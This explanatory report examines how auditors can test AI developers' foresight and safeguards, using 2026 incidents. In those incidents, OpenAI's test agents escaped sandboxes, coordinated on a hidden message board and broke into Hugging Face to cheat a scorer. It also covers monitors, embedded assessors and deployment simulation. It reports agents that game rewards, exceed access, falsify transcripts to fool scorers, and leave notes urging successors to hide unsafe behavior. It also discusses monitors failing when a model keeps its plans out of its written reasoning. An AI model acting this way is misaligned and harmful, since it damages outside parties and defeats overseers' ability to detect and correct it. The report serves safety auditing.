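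## The 2026 breaches by AI agents under test

The cause of an incident is easy to name afterward, so an auditor who asks a developer for the most likely causes of a serious incident learns most from answers the developer wrote beforehand. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their agents also broke into systems without permission. The Hugging Face breach is the best case for checking whether a developer foresaw the cause, because OpenAI and METR each published a long account of it on August 26.

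### How the breach unfolded

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that keep its public products from hacking, to find out what the models could do. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

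The agents could all reach one shared server, from which they installed software. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had been misusing the server since May.

| Dates (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 to 26 | Left notes for one another on the server and used it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed some of this in late May |
| June 26 to July 4 | Took administrator control of the server and eventually overloaded it | Responders to an alert on June 27 found the notes, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
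| July 5 to 7 | Lost access when OpenAI took the server offline | Found the takeover, closed the routes they knew of and restarted the tests |
| July 8 to 13 | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the breach |
| July 19 to 20 | Took over part of OpenAI's own research network | Traced an alert to the agents, linked them to Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

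The responders on June 27 knew about the message board, but OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that somebody had broken in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests used the message board between July 8 and 13. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly took part. Some ran experiments to help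 the group even though doing so was likely to ruin their own tasks. A few refused to join. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

### The apparent motive and the causes

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how ExploitGym scores its tasks. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had found them in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

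OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes this mistaken belief, but names attempts to look up solutions as a primary cause. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that already had the answers. METR also found that the agents recognized they were going beyond their assigned tasks and continued anyway.

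OpenAI identifies four patterns in the agents' behavior: reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended), persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and a tendency to adopt each other's goals. The evidence for persistence is good. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 percent), yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the research model's training runs, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it.

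OpenAI's own controls also failed. It used monitors to read the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too favorable because OpenAI made it after studying the incident and improving its monitoring. The company also admits that staff did not escalate early warnings properly.

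### The breaches at other developers

Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) recounts that Anthropic found its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and nobody noticed at the time. Freedman runs Fathom, and both authors advocate outside verification, but Anthropic has given a similar account of the accident.

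NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. The evidence about Google is weaker. Google contributed models to METR's assessment in early 2026, and The Decoder reports that METR documented misbehavior across all the major AI companies. But an agent can cheat inside a test without breaking into anyone else's systems.

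A misconfigured test environment was the immediate cause at Anthropic but only part of the cause at OpenAI. OpenAI had deliberately let its sandboxes reach the software server, which needed the internet to fetch packages, and the agents then found previously unknown flaws in that server. An auditor who checked only for tests connected to the internet by mistake might have caught Anthropic's problem but would probably have missed OpenAI's. The broader weakness at both companies was that they relied on a sealed test environment and did not find out promptly that it had failed.

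An auditor who knows only one company's record can easily underestimate such a cause. Suppose each of four developers has an independent 30 percent chance of a breach like this in a year. An auditor of one developer has a 70 percent chance of seeing no breach that year, but an auditor of all four has only a 24 percent chance. One company's record may also be incomplete. In June 2026, an auditor who relied on Anthropic's list of known incidents would have missed the three break-ins that had already happened. It is therefore worth asking every developer what it did in the week after a competitor disclosed a breach. Anthropic, for example, could have answered that it searched its own records.

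### What the developers had foreseen

Most of the ingredients of the Hugging Face breach were known before July 8.

| Ingredient | What was known beforehand |
|---|---|
| Agents cheat to earn rewards | OpenAI had published work on this about ten years earlier |
| Agents break out of sandboxes and use security flaws to reach the internet | METR's examples of agents exceeding their limits included both |
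| Agents may face tasks they cannot solve | OpenAI's models had failed 198 ExploitGym tasks on every attempt |
| Agents leave messages for each other on shared servers | Some OpenAI staff had seen this since late May |
| Hundreds of agents attack an outside company together | OpenAI knows of no earlier case |

The second row comes from a June progress report by METR (2026), which drew on METR's catalogue of agent incidents. Many of the incidents came from Anthropic's system cards, and METR notes that Anthropic had reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat. Anthropic therefore knew what its agents might do if they got the chance. A contractor's mistake gave them that chance, and a threat model limited to the agents' behavior would leave that mistake out.

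OpenAI had foreseen the danger at least in general terms, since it writes that it designed its sandbox controls to prevent unauthorized network activity, among other risks. But that is a category, like "misuse" in Larkfield's risk register. A specific path would run from an unsolvable task to a shared server, then to the internet, and finally to another company's systems. OpenAI also described the purpose of its controls after they had failed, so an auditor should ask for the threat model as it stood on July 7, with its revision history. The auditor should check how high this path ranked, and not only whether it was listed, because the Nimrod's fatal hazard was on a list too.

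Hindsight makes the incident look more predictable than it was. Readers of the table see only the warnings that turned out to matter, but OpenAI's staff saw them among many others. Even specialists did not expect it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators calls the incident "absolutely wild". It would be unfair to mark a developer down for failing to predict in April that hundreds of agents would organize themselves to carry out an attack.

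By the end of June, OpenAI no longer had to rely on prediction, because it had already had several near misses. On June 27, its responders linked a test to both the message board and suspicious network activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them should have led to an earlier response. The fairest criticism is that when OpenAI's own agents demonstrated a cause of incidents, the company did not add it to its list, or move it up if it was already there.

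### How to look for causes before an incident

Engineers in older industries have methods for finding causes without waiting for near misses. One of these, the fault tree, starts with the bad outcome and works backwards. For example, an agent under test gets into another company's systems only if it tries to leave its sandbox, it finds a route, and nobody stops it in time. The route can be an accidental connection or a flaw in a shared server.

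An analyst might guess that each round of testing has a 50 percent chance of an attempt, a 2 percent chance of an accidental connection, a 5 percent chance of a usable flaw, and a 20 percent chance that the monitors fail to stop the agent. The chance of at least one route, through a connection or a flaw, is then about 7 percent, and the chance of a breach is about 0.7 percent, or one round in 145. If the monitors do not cover the tests, the chance of a breach rises to about 3.5 percent, or one round in 29. These numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the conditions are independent, but building the tree would have prompted somebody to ask whether the monitors were on.

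In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists every way each component could fail, describes the effects, and usually scores them for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. For the software server, the list might include a crash, a corrupted package and a stolen password. It could easily omit agents leaving notes for each other, because at first no component had failed. OpenAI found that the agents created the first message board using permissions it had given them, without exploiting any flaw.

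System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is better at finding dangers of this kind because it treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them, then diagrams who controls what, through which actions and with what feedback. One such action at OpenAI was stopping a test. For each action, the analyst asks what would happen if somebody failed to take it, took it when it would do harm, took it too early or too late, or ended it too soon, and then works out how each of these could happen.

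| How the action can go wrong | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Nobody stops the test when they should | On June 27, on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| Staff end the stoppage too soon | Tests resumed on July 7, before the leaders in charge understood the message board |
| Staff stop the test too late | On July 20, OpenAI stopped the tests a week after the last intrusion at Hugging Face |

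Somebody could have written the left-hand column in May without imagining a message board, though the right-hand column is easy to fill in with hindsight. The obvious next step would have been to decide who must stop a suspicious test and on what evidence. STPA does not rank its many scenarios by likelihood, so a developer would still need tests and incident records to do that.

### A trial of these methods on a coding agent

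In June 2026, a month before the breach, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally (*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*). They reconstructed the company from public sources, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They did not use fault trees because these trace accidents to failing parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They rejected FMEA because it looks at components one at a time. They also thought it impossible to calculate the probability of a catastrophic loss of control, since none has ever happened.

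The first method, systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), checks an early description of a system for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback. Using it, Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The public documents were fairly detailed about access controls, sandboxes, monitoring and code review, but gave much less detail about who was in charge. Four duties had no named owner: setting access policy, assessing catastrophic risk and summarizing it each quarter, pausing or restricting systems, and reporting incidents. The documents identified who could expand the use of a model before an audit was complete, but not who could reduce it.

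With STPA, they found that delays in monitoring can make a sound response useless. They had assumed that the company's monitors take 30 minutes to react, and questioned whether this was fast enough. In the Hugging Face breach, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder, an average of almost 150 every half hour. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

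Analysts use the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) to look for danger in ordinary variations in people's work, even when nobody makes a clear mistake. For example, a reviewer might skim an agent's code in a busy week, while a colleague relaxes a monitor that has been producing too many alerts. Each change may be harmless alone. Carlucci and colleagues concluded that routine variation can gradually make safeguards less well matched to the risk and less independent of each other.

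The study did not predict the Hugging Face breach. It concerned agents at work rather than agents taking a hacking test, and a list of 50 gaps will probably contain something relevant to almost any accident. The study acknowledges that other analysts might find different hazards, and that a real company may have assigned these duties to people it has not named publicly. Still, in August OpenAI promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". This is close to one of the gaps the study had identified, and anyone could have found that gap from public documents before the breach.

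### Who investigates the root cause

On July 28, METR published its proposal for independent root-cause investigations. The next day it agreed with OpenAI on much narrower terms for the Hugging Face investigation. METR's researchers could examine which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. OpenAI also asked them to examine whether the test itself had contributed to the breach.

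The investigation's terms excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. They also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which left out the first message board in May and the later attack on its own network.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model involved. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, and these often made mistakes. The agents under test had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently to test a way of fooling the scorer, and METR could not rule out that it had missed more sophisticated tampering. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR reports that OpenAI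 removed nothing important without a note in the text. METR praised OpenAI for inviting outsiders in early and for giving them more data when they asked.

Outsiders have confirmed much of what the agents did, but the explanation for why the models were inclined to do it comes from OpenAI. The company found that probing increased during a training run that rewarded it, so training is a plausible root cause. METR has proposed an experiment that would test this much more directly by removing parts of the training data.

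Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony after a serious AI incident. They say that, as far as they know, everyone who has examined this breach had OpenAI's consent. Lord Cullen, by contrast, did not need Occidental's permission to investigate Piper Alpha. METR says its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate on September 30 about the breach, similar patterns across the industry, and how to anticipate future incidents.

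### California's suit against OpenAI

A state attorney general can investigate a company without its consent. The Associated Press reports in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. He alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about safety and endangered it by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits it made from them.

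According to NPR, California alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". The state says this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. It also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

California still has to prove these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem since the breach, which included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. He added that it would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office. Neither news report quotes him confirming or disputing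 the figure of 80.

If every major lab has identified the problem, that may help OpenAI in court, but it also makes the cause easier to foresee. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing what the state counts as a loss of control, how many tests OpenAI ran, and when the 80 cases occurred. If OpenAI knew about dozens of them before July 8, escape from a test environment should have been near the top of its list of likely causes. If it found most of them later, while reviewing its records, they are better evidence of how closely it had been watching its tests than of what it should have predicted.

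## Outside assessors inside OpenAI: testing whether safeguards work

OpenAI announced on November 16, 2026, the day California sued it, that four outside organizations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Much of their work concerns the auditor's fourth question, whether the mitigations work. Transluce, for example, will look at whether OpenAI's own tests for deception are good enough to detect it. None of the four had findings to report at the time of the announcement.

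### What the four agreements cover

All four assessors will study alignment, but their tasks differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
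| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) | Samples of transcripts, monitoring records and saved copies of the model from that run | Its findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, their raw reasoning, transcripts and safety case documents | Its own report, with redactions and nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
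| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or control, or that of its successors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not provoke it, models have not attempted it in internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

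There may already be evidence against the first claim. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach, began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users. If its agreement covers that model, Apollo will have to decide whether this counts as subversion.

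METR can set its own priorities within the one training run. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a second, wider test of OpenAI's monitoring, but they haven't agreed on what it will include.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published unusually detailed terms for its pilot with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, OpenAI decides each request, and the final report will list what OpenAI granted and refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings, including findings about internal models that Transluce cannot discuss publicly. The public will therefore learn least about these internal models, which only OpenAI's staff and a few approved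 assessors can test.

Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. This may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a firm that helps fix a system is in a poor position to certify it afterwards.

### Employee-like access, promised and delivered

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers think the agreements fall far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to have permission to talk to employees. Transluce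 says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to staff OpenAI has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz credits the company with voluntarily letting in capable critics, though he agrees that it has not kept Altman's promise. He also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

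The limits on conversation could matter more than the limits on documents. At Larkfield, the invented developer, the auditor learned about the overnight agents because she asked six engineers what worried them. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo with such a worry, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule keeps mistaken gossip out of the reports, but it also gives OpenAI early warning of what an assessor has heard. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

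Anthropic had given outsiders more freedom a month earlier. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

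If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer people who could catch the team's mistakes.

METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic has three levels of access, and at the lowest, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio does narrow reviews and needs permission to publish them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. One obvious difference is that a bank can't ask its examiners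 to leave. Despite METR's better access, readers could not check its November estimate of Anthropic's acceleration because of the redactions.

### Four ways to test a safeguard

An assessor with enough access could plant failures in an agent's ordinary activity without warning the people who run the monitor. Because she knows how many she planted, she can calculate the share the monitor missed, which nobody can do from real incidents alone. The result applies only to failures that resemble the planted ones, so she needs to plant realistic ones.

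OpenAI has a promising source of test cases for its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company gives AI "auditor agents" a lot of computing power to find conditions under which a model misbehaves. An auditor agent changes the task, watches the model's response and tries again. Models under this kind of pressure have used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and invented records to replace lost ones. OpenAI can then see whether its safeguards would detect and contain the behavior. The post does not give the share of cases the safeguards catch, which is the first figure an auditor would ask for.

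Drills test how people respond when a safeguard raises an alert. The assessor might send a realistic alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time how long someone with authority takes to stop the run. On June 27, OpenAI staff received an alert but let the hacking test continue, a weakness that testing only the monitor would not have exposed. Drills reveal little about detection, though, because the assessor supplies the alert. Staff who know the date in advance will also probably do better than usual.

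A developer can also compare incidents before and after it adds a safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model for long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. When a resource was missing, the model looked for it on other machines, including, without success, some that belonged to other employees. In a near miss, it ran a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

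OpenAI paused access, built new tests, improved the model's training, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is encouraging because the failures came from real work. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which of them helped, and the absence of serious circumvention over a few weeks may be luck.

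Better monitoring can also hide an improvement. Suppose agents cause 20 incidents a month and staff notice a quarter of them, or 5. If a new safeguard halves the incidents to 10 and a better monitor lets staff notice half, they will still count 5. An auditor who reads only the incident log would conclude that nothing had changed. Measuring the share of planted failures that staff notice would let her correct the count.

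Researchers can also test an assessment by training a model to misbehave and seeing whether the assessment exposes it. For instance, they might train a copy of a model to slip a security flaw into its code whenever a file has a certain name, and give the copy to testers who don't know this. If the testers declare the copy safe, their favorable verdict on an ordinary model is worth much less. If they find the misbehavior, the result is harder to interpret, because misbehavior trained in on purpose may be cruder than misbehavior that develops by accident. This method would suit Transluce, whose job is to judge OpenAI's tests rather than its models.

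Outside tests of internal monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic have found weaknesses at both companies. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI says it has since patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but that the testers, from METR and Redwood Research, had not verified the fixes. Verification was also incomplete before the release of GPT-5.5. OpenAI said outside testers had confirmed its repaired safeguards, but the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Because a repair is a new mitigation, it needs its own test, preferably by whoever found the fault.

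### Fifty planted failures and two layers

Suppose a tester plants 50 bad actions and a monitor catches 40, for an estimated catch rate of 80 percent. With only 50 trials, the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion, gives a 95 percent interval of about 67 to 89 percent. If the tester repeated the exercise many times, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. A developer that reports "80 percent" without the interval overstates how precisely it knows the rate, since the monitor might miss anywhere from one in nine bad actions to one in three.

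Suppose the developer adds a second safeguard that also catches 80 percent of bad actions. If the two fail independently, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of bad actions. If they always fail on the same actions, the second adds nothing, and both miss 20 percent. Between these two cases, the share that both miss is 4 percent plus 16 percent times the correlation between their failures, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 12 percent.

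Uncertainty about each layer's catch rate widens the range for the combined miss rate. If both layers catch only 67 percent of actions, together they miss 11 percent when their failures are independent and 33 percent when they fail on the same actions. A developer that advertises a 4 percent miss rate has assumed that the failures are independent and that its estimate of each layer's catch rate is exact.

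The tester can check whether the safeguards are independent, without planting more actions, by running the same 50 past both. The first misses 10. If the second is independent, it should catch about 8 of those 10. If it catches only 3, the two together miss 7 of 50, or 14 percent. Separate test reports would not reveal this problem, because the second safeguard could still score 40 out of 50 by also catching 37 of the 40 actions that the first caught.

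The mix of planted failures also matters. If the 50 consist of ten each of five kinds, the monitor could catch every action of four kinds and none of the fifth, and still score 80 percent. But an agent that stumbles on the fifth kind, or learns that it works, will succeed every time. The auditor should ask for the results by kind, starting with the failures nobody caught.

### Tests that a misaligned model might pass

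All of this is harder if the model recognizes the test, as METR worried it might in Anthropic's artificial scenarios. A clean result is then little evidence of safety, because a dangerous model might have produced it too.

OpenAI has some evidence about how much models change their behavior when tested. Some models reason a good deal about what an evaluator wants, which OpenAI calls metagaming. OpenAI expected these models to behave better in tests than in real use, but they respected warnings more often in real use. Models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing models. This is mildly reassuring, but the evidence is about how models respond to warnings, and a model that was deliberately hiding its aims might not follow the same pattern.

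The usual protection against such a model is to read its written reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier results on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, depended on being able to read and trust that reasoning. It considered the field unprepared for models that recognize tests and reason opaquely. The most important claim in Apollo's assessment is therefore the fourth, that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. If that claim is false, a clean record in testing and internal use is much weaker evidence for the second and third claims.

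A careful assessment can also be correct and still offer little reassurance. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated July 9, 2026, that found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models used for comparison. That same week, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack doesn't contradict the finding, because Apollo was comparing models and looking for a particular kind of danger, while the agents were mostly trying to cheat on a test. But anyone who took the finding to mean that the risk was low would have been badly misled.

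OpenAI says that fixed tests, observation of real use and adversarial auditing together give stronger evidence than any one of them alone. This is right if the methods miss different problems. But to the extent that they all rely on the model's written reasoning, they resemble the two safeguards that fail together, because a model could pass them all by keeping its plans out of that reasoning. METR and Goodfire could help, because METR will search training records for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, and Goodfire looks at the model's internal computations.

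The AI agents that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach made mistakes, which showed that assessors' own tools also need testing. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, also saw no good approach yet for overseeing many AI agents working together. Assessors who must delegate their reading to AI agents could plant a few known incidents among the transcripts and check whether the agents find them.

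### Money, access and the dismissed researchers

Like METR, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. The lack of payment removes the most obvious reason to flatter a client, but an assessor still needs the client's permission to return. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they have not settled the details, so Transluce must report frankly on a company with which it is still negotiating.

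OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds for screening, and OpenAI's protocols also cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that an investigation is not truly independent if the company decides so much about it.

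OpenAI's terms for publishing assessments have improved. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up. METR and Redwood could publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report on OpenAI's monitoring, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Apollo and Transluce can now explain publicly how redactions affect their conclusions, and OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it is unfavorable. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a flaw attackers could use, provided the report still describes the safeguard as the assessors found it.

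In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified. The three researchers say they fear OpenAI is retreating from its promise to embedded evaluators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. Another, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the investigators. Boise State Public Radio quotes him calling Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

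A company must be able to enforce confidentiality, and an outsider can't judge from these accounts whether the three broke a legitimate rule. Whether or not they did, the dismissals could affect the new assessments, because an employee who knows that colleagues lost their jobs over contact with outside evaluators will probably be more careful about what she tells Apollo. The assessors should ask OpenAI to put in writing what staff may share with them, and should treat a lack of complaints in interviews as weak evidence.

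A pooled fund could make assessors less dependent on their clients. Every large developer would contribute according to its size, and someone other than the developers would choose and pay the assessors. A developer could then no longer reward a lenient assessor with another contract. It could still refuse access, which is the main thing that assessors who already decline payment stand to lose.

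## Estimating rare failures from little data

Even an assessor with complete access and no ties to the developer cannot count events that have not happened yet. Some failures are common enough to count, though, and *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026) describes a way to forecast how often they will occur once the company releases a model. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation.

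Before releasing a new model, OpenAI takes recent conversations between users and an existing model, deletes the last reply and has the new model write a replacement. Another AI model then grades the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about tools or producing forbidden sexual content. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave once released. After the release, OpenAI grades real conversations in the same way to check the forecast.

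The company analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying details. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Models rarely recognized the simulation as a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ones and almost 100 percent of conventional tests.

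*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the research paper on the method, reports more mixed results. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts predicted it in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

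The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model does arithmetic with its web browser and presents this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a better guess. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they think engineers can probably reduce.

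The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the release. Afterwards it replaced them with forecasts from an improved simulation, but nobody on the team looked at the actual rates until the new forecasts were final. An auditor who asks how a developer knows its risks can collect such forecasts before a release and check them against the actual rates a month later. A developer that reports its forecasts were off by a factor of 21 has given the auditor better evidence than one that never made a forecast.

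An outside auditor can run a weaker version without the developer's data. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough to distinguish common failures from uncommon ones.

### The floor at 1 in 200,000 messages

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average and would have a 37 percent chance of containing none. New kinds of misbehavior are harder to find because nobody has written a grading rule for them. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 messages, they could therefore count on finding only those that occurred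 at least once in about 35,000 messages.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. But if a product handled 100 million conversations a day (an invented figure), this failure would happen about ten times a day.

Auditors could detect rarer failures with a larger sample, but graders make mistakes. If a failure occurs once in a million messages and the grader wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, false alarms will outnumber real cases by ten to one. People would have to read every flagged message to find the real failures.

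The most serious failures may not take place within a single conversation. OpenAI's simulation replays one turn by one model, whereas the Hugging Face breach involved hundreds of agents working together for days. OpenAI has extended the method to agents by simulating about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, with another model imitating the tools so that the new model could not damage anything real. A third model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. But the simulated sessions began from requests that employees had made to an earlier model, so they reveal little about what agents would do with new abilities or in situations nobody has put them in.

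### What a clean record proves

A record with no events still limits how high the event rate can plausibly be. If an event has the same small chance p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance is 5 percent. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, if a safeguard stops all of 300 planted failures, it could still be missing up to 1 percent of failures of that kind.

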